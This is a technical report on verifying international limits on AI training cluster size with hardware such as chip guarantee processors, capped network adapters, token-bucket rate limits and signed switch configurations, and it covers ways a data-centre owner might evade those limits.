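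The guarantee processor can be much simpler than the accelerator, which makes it easier for both sides to inspect. To guard against one manufacturer adding a hidden flaw, Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting three processors from different makers and acting on the majority result. The processor would accept new rules only if enough of the agreed parties signed them. Such updates would be useful for a cluster-size limit, because the cap needs to fall if sites gain more pods or compression improves. If the update rule required both governments' signatures, neither could raise the cap alone.

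The guarantee processor could be part of the main chip, where its signals would be hardest for an attacker to alter, but such chips would take years to replace those already in use. It could also be a separate part on the circuit board. A faster option is to reprogram processors that accelerators already have. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU, some of which run a system controller with access to everything in the chip. Changing their firmware would need Nvidia's help, because the chip accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne also see the network adapter as a promising host for the guarantee processor.

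The secure enclosure is a physical barrier around these parts. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify past use if inspectors visit. A tamper-responsive one permanently disables the accelerator when someone breaks in. Petrie and Aarne consider this necessary for guarantees about future use, since an owner could otherwise agree to a cap and later remove it openly.

The enclosure could surround one chip, a circuit board, a tray of several accelerators, or a whole rack. An enclosure around a single chip leaves every link exposed, so the chip should encrypt what it sends. An enclosure around a whole pod would physically protect the internal links, so only the outgoing cables would need limits. The chips in a sealed pod would form a fixed set without having to authenticate one another, but staff would have to break the seal to replace a failed part. The enclosure must also let out a lot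 of heat.

Counters already on the H100 offer a cheaper starting point. According to Ansari's summary of RAND's account, they record traffic over NVLink and PCIe (the connection to the host server), along with calculations, memory accesses and power use. Designers could add circuits that enforce a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this the weakest of three designs for measuring use on the chip, because firmware can access the counters and Nvidia built them for debugging, not for use against a hostile owner.

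A total for each port would also be the wrong measurement, because the same NVLink port may carry both permitted traffic within the pod and forbidden traffic to another pod. On the H200, which has the same NVLink speed as the H100, one chip can send 450 GB/s, or 3.6 million times Scher and Thiergart's cap for a whole pod. It could use up the pod's hourly allowance in a millisecond, and the extra traffic would be too small to notice in the port's total for the day. The counter has to separate traffic by destination, so it too depends on reliable identities.

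### Counting every exit

A cap on NVLink alone does not limit PCIe, which the host uses to send the accelerator data and instructions. A full-width fifth-generation PCIe connection carries about 64 GB/s each way, roughly a seventh of the H200's NVLink speed. *Understanding Multi-GPU Topologies Within a Single Host* notes that actual speeds are often lower because traffic passes through shared components and the CPU.

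O'Gara and colleagues point out that an evader could send data over PCIe to the host and from there to other accelerators. They expect this to slow training and suggest adding delay to PCIe connections to slow it further. But training across pods might lose little speed. The PCIe connections of 128 chips could together carry about 8 TB/s, roughly 60 times what ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B needs between pods, so three of those connections would be enough. Extra delay would barely affect low-communication training, because it rarely exchanges data.

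In many servers, PCIe is also the normal route to the scale-out network, because the adapter uses it to read the accelerator's memory. A cap on NVLink alone would leave that network unrestricted. The 2022 export rule avoided this gap by adding up the bandwidth of all of a chip's inputs and outputs, and a cluster-size limit would have to do the same.

Capping PCIe directly would be awkward because the host needs it to load models, and the accelerator cannot detect whether data sent to the host will stay there or travel to another building. Dividing the allowance is also difficult. If the 128 chips shared a pod's 125 KB/s equally, each would get slightly less than 1 KB/s, but prompts may enter the pod through only a few chips. A single chip that received all the prompts in the Llama example would need 85 KB/s, about 87 times its equal share. The chips would have to report their use to one another,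 or one chip would have to serve as the only gateway. No published proposal appears to choose between these options.

Encryption could make the route that data takes less important. O'Gara and colleagues propose that accelerators encrypt all their outgoing interconnect traffic, so that only chips with the right keys can read it. Data for other members of the pod could then pass through a host, adapter or switch at full speed, because no chip outside the pod could use it. Only traffic entering or leaving the pod, such as prompts and answers, would have to count towards the cap. The H100 has circuits that encrypt PCIe traffic, but O'Gara and colleagues expect that NVLink ports would need them too.

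NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a commercial feature that somewhat resembles restricting GPUs to a small fixed set. It assigns eight GPUs of the H100's generation and four switch chips to one virtual machine, and the GPUs can exchange data directly only over NVLink. The feature protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server. The operator chooses whether to use it, so it would not stop an owner from building a larger cluster.

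### Chains of permitted links

Even if a chip covers all its external connections, it can count only its own traffic and authenticate only the chips it communicates with. It cannot directly observe those chips' connections to others. This is a serious problem for the adjustable cap.

Suppose each chip may communicate with only two others. Chip A sends its gradients to B, which adds its own and passes the sum to C. All three chips obey the limit, yet C has received A's contribution. The owner can extend the chain to all 16,384 accelerators at the example site.

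Training software already uses such chains. In a ring all-reduce, a standard way to average gradients, the chips form a closed ring and each sends data only to the next. Each of the N chips divides its gradients into N pieces. The pieces move around the ring for N − 1 steps, and each chip adds its own values as they pass. The completed sums then go around for another N − 1 steps so that every chip receives them all. In total, each chip sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of its gradients, which is less than twice their size however large the ring. But a larger ring adds delay because it takes more steps.

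A higher limit on connections removes most of that delay. If each chip could connect to up to 127 others, the owner could link all the site's chips together instead of dividing them into pods of 128. The chips could be arranged in a cube with 26 positions along each side, with each chip connected to every other chip in its three rows. Each would have at most 75 connections, and if every position were filled, data could travel between any two chips in three hops or fewer. The cube has room for 17,576 chips, more than the site contains.

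Executive Order 14110 dealt with chains by counting indirect connections as part of the same cluster. A chip cannot detect indirect connections from its own measurements, but it can enforce membership in a fixed group. The manufacturer gives every chip a pod number that the owner cannot change, and the chip allows fast links only to chips with the same number. Every chip in a chain of fast links then has the same number, so the chain cannot leave the pod, and each chip only has to check the chips it communicates with. The limit holds as long as the manufacturer gives each number to no more than 128 chips and nobody can copy a chip's secret key.

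*Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests another approach, in which each pair of chips needs explicit permission from a governor before it can communicate. To limit cluster size, the governor could keep a list of permitted pairs and refuse any new link that would join two pods. A pod of 128 chips has 8,128 possible pairs, so the example site would need just over a million permissions instead of 16,384 pod numbers. This is a manageable amount of data, and the approach makes repairs easier because the governor cancels a failed chip's permissions and issues 127 new ones for its replacement.

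Both approaches can fail if an attacker compromises only a few chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between pods whose other chips still comply. At the example site, one compromised chip in each pod would total 128, less than 1% of all chips. Each chip's PCIe connection could carry several thousand times the traffic that low-communication training needs. Inspectors would have to check about 380 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of including at least one that the owner had altered.

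## Limits built into the network adapter

Data leaving a server for the scale-out network has to pass through a network adapter, which an operator can replace without replacing the accelerator. A cap built into an adapter could therefore reach existing clusters much sooner than one built into a new chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with a built-in guarantee processor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, from when the manufacturer starts work. Operators already swap adapters routinely. Amazon, for example, fits its own in Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks.

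In one version of FlexHEG, the adapter becomes an "interlock", a gate on the main path for data entering or leaving the accelerator. The verifier doesn't have to understand or trust the accelerator, so one design could work with several makes of accelerator. The adapter also has less traffic to handle than a gate closer to the chip would. An H100 exchanges about 3 TB/s with its memory and 900 GB/s over NVLink, but only 128 GB/s over the PCIe connection that leads to the adapter.

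The adapter carries less traffic because most of the accelerator's data takes other routes, which is a weakness. An adapter can guard the exit from a whole scale-up group, but not from each accelerator in it, so the secure enclosure would have to surround the group. Petrie and Aarne also expect large cloud companies to face high costs, since they already have their own protocols and hardware for configuring and encrypting their networks.

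### From signed firmware to a delayed packet

No published proposal appears to set out a complete procedure for enforcing a cluster-size limit in adapters. The parts are familiar, though, and could work together as follows:

1. At power-on, a protected circuit checks the signature on the adapter's firmware and refuses to run anything unsigned. It also rejects versions older than the last one installed, so the owner cannot return to firmware with a higher cap.
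2. The firmware loads a signed list of permitted peers, which are the other adapters in the same pod.
3. The adapter sets up encrypted sessions with those peers and with nobody else.
4. It sends traffic to its peers at full speed and counts the bytes in all other packets, in each direction.
5. If the count exceeds the allowance, the adapter delays the excess packets or drops them.

As with encryption on the chip, the sessions separate permitted traffic from the rest, because adapters in other pods lack the keys. Network addresses could not do this reliably, because the owner assigns them and could give a permitted address to a machine in another pod. The adapters count traffic in both directions, so even if the owner removes the cap from one adapter, an unaltered adapter in the receiving pod still admits only the allowed rate.

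Petrie and Aarne call their protocol for setting up the sessions "encrypted cluster formation". The owner first declares which devices will send data to which, identifying each by a unique ID. Every guarantee processor reads its own destinations from this declaration and looks up their public keys. It then generates a random session key, encrypts the key separately for each approved destination, and sends it. The receivers decrypt the session key and load it into the circuits that will decrypt incoming data. From then on, the devices encrypt data with AES-GCM, a fast standard cipher that also reveals whether anyone has altered a message.

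The public keys could come from a table that is stored on each device and normally supplied by the manufacturer. For an international agreement, each party that monitors manufacturing could publish its own table, and outsiders could compare them. Alternatively, the devices could request permission from an external governance system, which could set a bandwidth or time limit on each connection. This second approach suits a cluster-size limit better, because the system could keep pods apart as the governor in *Keep the Future Human* does. However, the prover would then need an outside body's approval to set up a cluster.

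Each sender uses one session key for all its destinations, since AI workloads often send the same data to many devices. A pod of 128 adapters therefore needs only 128 session keys, compared with 8,128 if every pair had its own. But a compromised adapter holds the keys of every device that sends to it, so an attacker could read or forge their messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders periodically sign a record of what they have sent, which would expose forgeries.

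Signatures would not stop the owner from evading the cap by extracting a session key and loading it into an altered adapter in another pod. That adapter could then read diverted traffic that the sender had treated as internal. The keys therefore need as much protection as the firmware.

Encryption also interferes with a common way to speed up training, in which switches add up the gradients passing through them. Petrie and Aarne would include these switches in the encrypted group, so that they could decrypt the gradients, add them and encrypt the result. Encryption speed should be less of a problem, because adapters such as Nvidia's ConnectX-8 already have encryption circuits and handle up to 800 Gb/s.

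### A token bucket for 1 Mb/s

Network engineers commonly enforce an average rate with an algorithm called a token bucket. The "tokens" are permissions to send data and have nothing to do with the tokens of a language model, so "credit" is a clearer word here. The adapter stores its credit as a number of bytes. Under a 1 Mb/s cap, the credit grows by 125,000 bytes a second up to a fixed maximum, which in this example is 1.25 million bytes, or ten seconds' worth. For each packet bound for a destination outside the pod, the adapter takes three steps:

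1. Add the credit earned since the last update, but never go above the maximum.
2. If there is enough credit for the packet, send it and subtract its size.
3. If not, hold the packet in a queue until there is enough credit, or drop it if the queue is full.

Incoming packets have a separate bucket that works the same way. In any period of *t* seconds, each bucket lets through at most 1.25 MB plus 125 KB × *t*.

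The limit would rarely slow ordinary inference. A long prompt of 100,000 tokens takes up about 213 KB at 17 bits per token. A full bucket could admit five such prompts at once, and the credit used by each would return in 1.7 seconds. The limit would slow joint training much more. In Scher and Thiergart's low-communication example, a pod sends 8.12 GB about every ten minutes. The first 1.25 MB would leave immediately, but the rest would take 18 hours.

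A larger bucket allows larger bursts but does not raise the long-term rate. If the bucket held 8.12 GB, the adapter could send one full update at once, but the next would have to wait 18 hours for the bucket to refill. An agreement can therefore set a looser limit on bucket size than on fill rate.

Loading a model still requires an exception. For Llama 3.1 405B, the verifier could sign a permit for a single inbound credit of 810 GB, plus a few percent for packet headers. The permit would name one source and expire after an hour, and the credit would never refill. A 400 Gb/s adapter could receive the model in about 16 seconds if the storage could supply it that fast. One load would be enough for the whole pod, because the pod's internal links could copy the model to the other accelerators.

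The outbound cap would stay in force during the load and would delay the receiver's acknowledgements. Under ordinary internet protocols, a receiver acknowledges roughly every second packet. With 1,500-byte packets, the load would produce about 270 million acknowledgements of at least 64 bytes each, or 17 GB in total, which would take more than 38 hours to send at 1 Mb/s. To avoid this delay, the adapter's signed firmware could write the acknowledgements itself. They could then be exempt from the cap, because the owner would have little opportunity to hide gradients in them.

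### What cloud adapters already do

Cloud companies have a similar problem when they rent out whole servers. The customer controls the software on the server, so the company cannot rely on that software to enforce its network rules. Many companies use data processing units (DPUs) instead. Petrie and Aarne cite Amazon's Nitro system, which isolates virtual machines by moving security-sensitive work from the server to its network card.

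NVIDIA's BlueField-4 DPU has a 64-core processor, up to 128 GB of memory, up to 512 GB of storage, and a separate programmable processor for the data passing through it. NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions* describes a service that runs a network router on the DPU's own cores. Another service looks for attacks by reading parts of the server's memory from the DPU, so it does not depend on software that an attacker may already control.

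DPUs can also work without special software on the server. BlueField-4 can imitate standard devices, including NVMe disks and the virtual devices common in cloud servers, so the server needs only its ordinary drivers and plays no part in enforcement. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle at the front end, since AMD's *High-Performance Front-End Networking* lists a fully programmable DPU that handles two 200 Gb/s connections at full rate.

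These products are good evidence that an adapter can enforce rules against whoever controls the server, but much weaker evidence that it can enforce them against its own owner. A cloud company holds the administrator credentials for its DPUs and can change a rate limit whenever it wants, and a prover with ordinary DPUs could do the same. An agreement would need adapters that accept new firmware and settings only if both sides have signed them, and no such product appears to be on sale.

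### Early prototypes

In 2026, Amodo, a British research and development company, built a prototype that uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of each server tray, a drawer in a rack that holds a few accelerators. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the work a success and say it gives reason to think interconnect limits are viable. They do not report its speeds, its workloads or any attempts to defeat it, so their account supports only the conclusion that a limit can run on a DPU at the edge of a tray.

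In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Milton estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on AI verification. He runs Amodo and is arguing for more public funding, so he has an interest in showing that the field is neglected.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans for a more demanding test. The 18-month project will equip two eight-H100 servers with a programmable adapter called FlexNIC and a traffic shaper, which delays packets to hold traffic to a set rate. The servers will run real workloads at a government-funded research institute, which will choose the attacks without showing Lucid its plan. The results will be published even if the defences fail. The planned attacks include flooding the network and sending data over hidden routes. One of the project's goals is to detect traffic above an approved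 threshold.

Estimates of how soon such limits could be ready depend on how secure the limits must be. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think engineers could deploy simple software limiters in a couple of person-weeks, but the owner could easily falsify the limiters' readings. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that secure limiters, with limits as low as 100 Kb/s, could be implemented with a year's lead time. That estimate is an informed guess until an independent team has attacked a working system.

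Even a successful test on 16 accelerators would leave the problem of scale unsolved. Lucid Computing says the hardest parts of moving to a large cluster are the number of devices in the data path and proving that each is correctly installed. An eight-accelerator server from Cisco has ten adapters. If the example site used such servers, it would have 2,048 of them, with 20,480 adapters to install and check.

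### Traffic that avoids the adapter

Adapter limits do not cover scale-up traffic, including the data that Nvidia's accelerators exchange over NVLink and AMD's exchange over xGMI, a similar connection described in Juniper's *AMD Configuration*. Network taps inside a data centre have a similar gap. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that a tap can capture traffic at its own level of the network or on its way to a higher one, but can miss traffic that stays at lower levels.

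The gap is more serious when the scale-up group is larger. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* assumes that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia accelerators performs about 2.9 × 10^17 useful operations a second in training. At that speed, a rack would take about four years to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B. At the same speed per chip, a group of 384 chips, the size of Huawei's CloudMatrix, would take about nine months, and a group of 9,216, as in Google's Ironwood systems, would take about twelve days. These times are rough because real chips differ in speed.

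Some accelerators have network ports on the chip itself. Intel's Gaudi chips, for example, have built-in Ethernet ports that connect them to each other within a server and to the wider network. For these accelerators, a limit in the adapter is a limit in the chip. It can cover both scale-up and scale-out traffic, but the verifier cannot add it by installing another company's adapter. The PCIe connection still needs its own limit.

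Ports on a server's other networks need limits too. In its *Cluster Technical Requirements*, the American company SF Compute requires the clusters it accepts to have at least three networks: one for customers and storage, one to connect the accelerators, and one for management.

A single uncapped management port can defeat the limit for an entire pod. The management network is easy to overlook because it is slow by data-centre standards. SF Compute considers 1 Gb/s sufficient and prefers a management port that the server's operating system can use. But 1 Gb/s is 125 MB/s, more than nine times what a whole pod needs for low-communication training in Scher and Thiergart's example. The pod's fast internal links could bring all 128 accelerators' updates to one server, which could then send them out through its management port.

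### Why separate allowances add up

Caps on individual ports can add up to far more than the intended limit. If each of a pod's 128 adapters may send 1 Mb/s outside the pod, the pod can send 128 Mb/s, or 16 MB/s. Low-communication training needs only 13.1 MB/s, so the limit would not slow it. Installing one capped device per tray or server reduces the total but does not solve the problem. The table assumes that each device allows 1 Mb/s of outside traffic and does not restrict traffic within the pod.

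| Where the capped devices sit | Devices in a pod of 128 | Combined allowance | Slowdown of low-communication training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each accelerator | 128 | 16 MB/s | none |
| Each tray of four accelerators | 32 | 4 MB/s | 3.3 times |
| Each server of eight accelerators | 16 | 2 MB/s | 6.6 times |
| The whole pod | 1 | 0.125 MB/s | 105 times |

Giving each adapter an equal 1 Mb/s share of the allowance would work no better than giving one to each chip, since prompts may arrive unevenly. The simplest remedy is to give the whole allowance to one adapter and make it the pod's gateway. The other 127 could communicate only with their peers, so they would not have to coordinate with one another over the allowance. But the owner would have to route all prompts and answers through one server, and a failed gateway would cut off the pod until a spare took over.

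A more flexible scheme would keep one token bucket for the whole pod and share its credit among the adapters. An adapter that needed to send data outside the pod would request credit, perhaps 5 KB at a time, from another adapter acting as coordinator. The coordinator would subtract the amount from the shared bucket and reply with a signed, numbered grant. Each grant would work only once, so the pod's total could not exceed the cap however unevenly the traffic was spread. A lost message would waste some credit but would not create any. An altered adapter could still ignore the scheme and send at full speed, so the pods receiving its traffic would need to enforce their own inbound caps.

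Lucid Computing proposes a third remedy, a single separate device at the pod's boundary. The device, a traffic shaper, would limit each pod of 72 accelerators to 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over a minute. This limit is a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's cap. Lucid assumes much faster inference, with each pod reading up to 450,000 tokens a second, and allows for prompts full of images, which it estimates could need 30 to 60 MB/s.

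Lucid relies on two other restrictions to make up for the higher cap. Each pod has only enough memory to run a model of today's largest size, so training one ten times larger would require the memory of 36 to 71 pods. A router also sends each incoming request to a random pod, which makes it hard for pods holding different parts of a model to exchange work. Lucid estimates that training the larger model would take at least 350 times as much accelerator time as without the restrictions. That figure comes from an analysis by an AI model, and nobody has built or attacked the complete design.

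The design offers much less protection when a model is small enough to train in one pod. Under Scher and Thiergart's assumptions, low-communication training on a rack this fast would need about 73 MB/s, well below Lucid's cap of 125 MB/s. Random routing would also hinder this training less, because every pod needs the same averaged update and it matters little which pod receives a copy first. Lucid acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker for models smaller than current frontier models.

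Placing the devices still farther out would require fewer of them but miss the traffic between pods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a secure gateway on the link between a data centre and the outside world, which would record a fingerprint of all traffic for later checking. A cap there could hinder training across several sites, but it would not stop the 128 pods at the example site from training together, because their gradients would never leave the building.

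## Limits built into switches

Data travelling from one pod to another over the scale-out network normally passes through a switch. If all of a pod's outside traffic uses one exit, a switch there can apply a single cap to the total. This prevents the separate allowances of 128 adapters from adding up to far more than the intended limit. Because a switch joins many cables, it can also enforce a list of which ports may exchange data and compare the devices attached to it with an approved cabling plan, neither of which an adapter or accelerator can do on its own.

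### Firmware rules in an ordinary switch

No published proposal appears to set out firmware rules for a cluster-size limit in switches, but existing functions suggest a workable procedure. Suppose that all 128 accelerators in a pod connect to one switch, which has one more port leading outside:

1. At power-on, a protected circuit checks the signature on the switch's firmware.
2. The firmware loads a configuration that both sides have signed. It lists the inside ports, the outside port, the cap, and the device that belongs at the far end of each cable.
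3. The switch checks the identity of every attached device and turns off any port that does not match the plan.
4. It forwards packets between inside ports at full speed.
5. At the outside port, it applies a token bucket in each direction, as the capped adapter would.

Commercial switches already have most of these functions. NVIDIA sells its Spectrum-6 switches with secure boot, which covers the first step. Switches also have access-control lists, tables of rules that permit or block packets by port or address. NVIDIA's *Accelerated Ethernet Switching for AI and the Cloud* gives a maximum of 512,000 entries, whereas a list of every permitted sender-receiver pair in a pod of 128 would need only 16,256. A list based on ports would be shorter still, and harder to evade, because an owner can change an address with a command but has to move a cable to change a port.

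The outside port should drop excess packets rather than pause senders. Cisco runs its AI clusters with priority flow control, which pauses senders when a switch's queue fills up. A pause can also hold back packets bound for other destinations, so a queue at a 1 Mb/s exit could stall the fast traffic inside the pod. A Spectrum-6 chip can store 160 MB of waiting packets, according to NVIDIA, and a queue that size would take 21 minutes to clear under the 1 Mb/s cap.

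As with adapters, the main weakness is that the owner controls the settings. Secure boot does not stop an administrator from raising a port's rate or editing its access list. NVIDIA's *Networking for the Era of AI* (2025) explains that one program, the subnet manager, configures all the switches in an InfiniBand network. A verifier would have one program to check, but the owner could also change the whole network from one place.

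Some large training networks now use settings that rarely change, which would make signed configurations easier to introduce. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) describes a system that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters. The sending adapter writes the route into each packet's address, naming every switch. Each switch looks up the next one in a table that engineers fill in at installation and almost never change. Requiring switches to accept only tables signed by both sides would barely disrupt daily operations.

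Software on every server in these clusters also sends probe packets along chosen routes to find broken links. A verifier with its own trusted machine in each pod could use the same method to check that no fast route connects two pods. The probes would test only the routes the verifier knew about, so they could not reveal a hidden cable.

The switch itself has other ports through which data could leave. Each of NVIDIA's main Spectrum-6 models has two or three network ports for management, a serial port and a USB socket. Altered firmware could copy data from the fast ports to these, so the signed configuration has to restrict them too.

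### A signed limit on network size

A switch could store a signed maximum network size and block any link that would exceed it. No published proposal appears to describe such a switch. The closest is O'Gara and colleagues' adjustable cap, which in one version of their design limits the total number of interconnected chips.

Before activating a link, two switches would exchange signed lists of all the accelerators each could reach. The link would start only if the combined list had no more than 128 entries. The lists would include accelerators reached through other switches, so the owner could not evade the limit by chaining switches together.

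This design needs cryptographic identities for the accelerators or their adapters. Counting ports is not enough, because an owner could connect an ordinary switch to one port and attach dozens of accelerators to that switch. The signed switch would have to refuse the connection unless the ordinary switch passed on the identities of everything attached to it.

Even an accurate count of endpoints can fail to limit a cluster's size if the owner builds several networks. Cisco's cabling scheme connects each of a server's eight ports to its own leaf switch, and an owner could adapt it to build eight separate networks. Each would have 128 endpoints, one from each of 128 servers. Every network would comply, but the servers would contain 1,024 accelerators, and NVLink inside each server would join the eight networks. The layout is realistic, since *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform*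 (2025) describes a training cluster with a similar "rails-only" network, which its builders chose to save switches and simplify the wiring.

With two ports on each adapter, the method extends to the whole example site. The owner could arrange the 16,384 accelerators in a grid of 128 rows and 128 columns, with one network for each row and one for each column. Each of the 256 networks would have exactly 128 endpoints, yet data could pass between any two accelerators with a single relay. As with chips, the remedy is to give each accelerator a permanent pod number and have switches admit only one pod number to each network. The switches would then primarily enforce pod membership, and the endpoint count would be a secondary check.

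### A visible choice between two speeds

Scher and Thiergart propose a device that relies much less on software. It would have a physical setting with two positions, one for about 1 Mb/s and the other for ordinary speeds such as 400 Gb/s. Security cameras would monitor the setting, and inspectors would make random visits to check for changes to the network. Unplugging cables would achieve much the same result, but Scher and Thiergart doubt this would be desirable in the long term.

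The proposal does not specify what happens inside the device, which determines how much a camera image proves. If the lever only signals the firmware, altered firmware can ignore it. A better design would have the lever physically move the cable's connection between a fast path and a slow one, with the slow path made of parts that cannot run much faster than the cap. Those parts would have to be unusual, since standard Ethernet cables typically carry at least 1 Gb/s. Inspectors could test a sample of the devices by trying to send data through them at higher speeds.

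The cameras would have to record continuously, because at 400 Gb/s one minute in the fast position would carry as much data as nine months in the slow one. In Scher and Thiergart's low-communication example, a pod could send its whole 8.12 GB update in about a sixth of a second. A mechanism that took a minute to change position would let a camera catch each change by saving one image every few seconds. A sealed counter of the bytes that passed during a permitted fast period would show whether the owner had loaded one model or moved much more data.

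In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of interconnect limits in networking equipment as high and estimated that development would take less than two years. No device with such a setting appears to be on sale yet. They consider the cameras and inspections straightforward but expect secret communication devices to be harder to rule out. A hidden radio with the speed of a 5G phone, about 500 Mb/s, could send data at nearly five times the rate a pod needs for low-communication training. They suggest surrounding each pod with a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

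Because the setting is easy to reverse, governments could permit larger clusters if training became safer, and a state might be more willing to sign an agreement that it could leave without scrapping its chips. But a new government could abandon the agreement and quickly restore its full clusters. Scher and Thiergart compare this to the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal and conclude that a limit meant to last for decades would have to be more permanent. The setting suits an agreement that mainly aims to detect violations, because a change to it would be obvious.

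### How port count affects cluster size

The number of ports on a switch determines how many accelerators a network can join at full speed. A network is non-blocking if all its accelerators can send and receive at their maximum rates at the same time. This requires each leaf switch to have as many links to other switches as to accelerators.

If a switch has *k* ports, a leaf switch uses *k*/2 for accelerators and *k*/2 for uplinks. In a two-tier network, every spine switch has one link to each leaf, so there can be at most *k* leaves. The maximum is therefore:

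*k* × *k*/2 = *k*²/2 accelerators

A third tier goes above the first two. The lower tiers form blocks, each with *k*/2 leaf switches and *k*/2 middle switches, so a block serves *k*²/4 accelerators. A top switch has one link to each of up to *k* blocks, which gives:

*k* × *k*²/4 = *k*³/4 accelerators

With 64-port switches, two tiers can connect 2,048 accelerators and three tiers can connect 65,536. The example site has 16,384, so it needs three tiers. It would have 16 blocks of 1,024 accelerators, each with 32 leaf and 32 middle switches, for a total of 512 of each kind. The middle switches would have 16,384 uplinks, which would fill 256 top switches. The whole network would use 1,280 switches.

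Switches on sale today can have many more ports. Broadcom (2026) announced in March that its Tomahawk 6 chip, with a capacity of 102.4 Tb/s, was shipping in production volume. An analyst quoted in the announcement says one chip can connect 512 accelerators, four times as many as the permitted pod contains. Marvell offers a chip with the same capacity and up to 512 lanes. NVIDIA sells a Spectrum-6 switch with 2,048 ports of 200 Gb/s, but it contains four switch chips, so it is perhaps better thought of as four switches in one box.

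An operator can divide the same 102.4 Tb/s into a few fast ports or many slow ones. The table applies the formulas to a single network in which every accelerator has one port.

| Ports per switch | Speed of each port | Maximum in two tiers | Switches for the example site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.6 Tb/s | 2,048 | 1,280, in three tiers |
| 128 | 800 Gb/s | 8,192 | 640, in three tiers |
| 256 | 400 Gb/s | 32,768 | 192, in two tiers |
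| 512 | 200 Gb/s | 131,072 | 96, in two tiers |

An inspector cannot tell how many ports a switch provides by looking at it. NVIDIA's SN6600 has 64 main sockets, but splitter cables and a change of settings give it up to 512 ports. Cisco (2025) says that its older switch with 64 ports of 400 Gb/s can provide 256 ports of 100 Gb/s. A large port count also allows pods to be separated by firmware alone, without separate switches. For example, four pods could share one 512-port switch.

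A treaty limit on switch ports would be a poor way to limit cluster size. To hold a non-blocking network to 128 accelerators, the treaty would have to cap switches at 16 ports and networks at two tiers. Owners could still exceed 128 by accepting some blocking. With 64-port switches, for example, an owner could connect 63 accelerators to each leaf and leave one port for an uplink. One spine switch could then join 64 leaves and 4,032 accelerators, almost twice the maximum for a non-blocking two-tier network of the same switches. At 400 Gb/s, each uplink would carry 50 GB/s. Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 64 GB/s for each group of 63 H100s, so it would run about a fifth slower. Low-communication training would barely slow down.

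### Capping 128 boundaries

To enforce the limit throughout the three-tier network, inspectors would have to check the firmware of 1,280 switches and compare 49,152 cables (16,384 per tier) with the plan. A cap at the pod boundaries would need far fewer trusted devices.

The owner could rebuild the example site with its existing switches. Each pod of 128 would use four leaf switches and two more to connect them. Removing one internal link in each pod would make room for an exit. The 128 pods would use 768 switches and have 128 exits, each with one capped device. The owner could run any firmware on the other switches, because altering them would not create a new route out of the pod.

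Inspectors should have the 512 surplus switches removed or locked away, since the owner could use them to rebuild the larger network. A newer switch with 256 ports of 400 Gb/s could serve a whole pod and still have ports left over. Inspectors would need to block the spare ports, but they could trace the cables from one switch much more easily than from six.

This arrangement replaces a difficult software problem with a physical one. The verifier no longer has to trust every switch, but it must be confident that no other cable leaves the pod. The owner would also lose some flexibility, because a failed accelerator would need a replacement within the same pod, whereas an operator of one large network can assign any working machine to a job.

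### Parallel networks

Modern clusters often have several parallel networks, so capping the switches in one of them may have little effect. Araujo and colleagues split each adapter's 800 Gb/s connection into eight 100 Gb/s links and connect each link to a separate network, called a plane. Their 51.2 Tb/s switches then have 512 ports instead of 64, so two tiers can join 131,072 accelerators, using three-fifths as many switches and two-thirds as many optical parts as a three-tier network. With three-fifths as many switches, the example site would need 768 instead of 1,280. AMD's model of a two-tier network for 32,000 accelerators has the same ratio of switches to accelerators.

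Other developers use similar designs. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes planes connected only through the adapters, each of which joins all of them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that two tiers of switches in several planes can serve more than 10,000 endpoints. In a test on 2,048 accelerators, training ran almost as fast as on a single-plane network.

A cap therefore has to cover every plane. If the verifier capped seven of the eight planes, each adapter would keep one uncapped link of 100 Gb/s. A pod of 128 would then have 1.6 TB/s of uncapped bandwidth, about twelve times what ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B needs between pods. The adapters that Araujo and colleagues describe stop using a route within tens of microseconds if it loses packets, so they would automatically move the data away from the capped planes.

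Separate allowances also add up across planes. If each of the eight planes had its own 1 Mb/s exit, the pod could send 8 Mb/s in total, and the slowdown of low-communication training would fall from 105 times to 13 times. To prevent this, either one device must limit the combined traffic of all eight planes, or seven of the planes must have no exit.

The pod's one permitted exit would also have to serve the networks that carry other kinds of traffic, such as storage and management. Cisco's cluster of 512 accelerators uses 24 switches to join the accelerators, 14 for storage and users, and eight for management, so nearly half of its switches are outside the accelerator network. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* describes a cluster in which any server can send about 200 Gb/s to storage over a physically separate network. That is 25 GB/s, almost 2,000 times what a whole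 pod needs for low-communication training.

### Direct cables and optical circuit switches

Some accelerators exchange data without using a packet switch. In Google's published design for its fourth-generation TPU, each chip connects directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. Chips relay data through the grid to more distant chips. A cap built into Ethernet or InfiniBand switches would not apply to any of this traffic.

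An owner could also evade a cap by cabling servers directly to each other. Many adapters have more than one port, or can split one port into several. The owner could run a cable from a server in each pod to a server in the next, and connect the last pod back to the first. A ring through all 128 pods would need only 128 cables. At 400 Gb/s, the pods could average their compressed updates in about a third of a second. Inspectors would therefore have to follow the cables from the servers as well as the switches, and check that every adapter port was either empty or connected to an approved device.

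Google joins blocks of 64 TPUs through optical circuit switches. An ordinary switch reads the address on every packet, but an optical circuit switch only steers light from one fibre into another, often with tiny mirrors. It creates a fixed path between two transceivers without turning the light into electrical signals, so it can't count bytes, check identities or slow traffic to 1 Mb/s. It can only connect two blocks at full speed or leave them unconnected.

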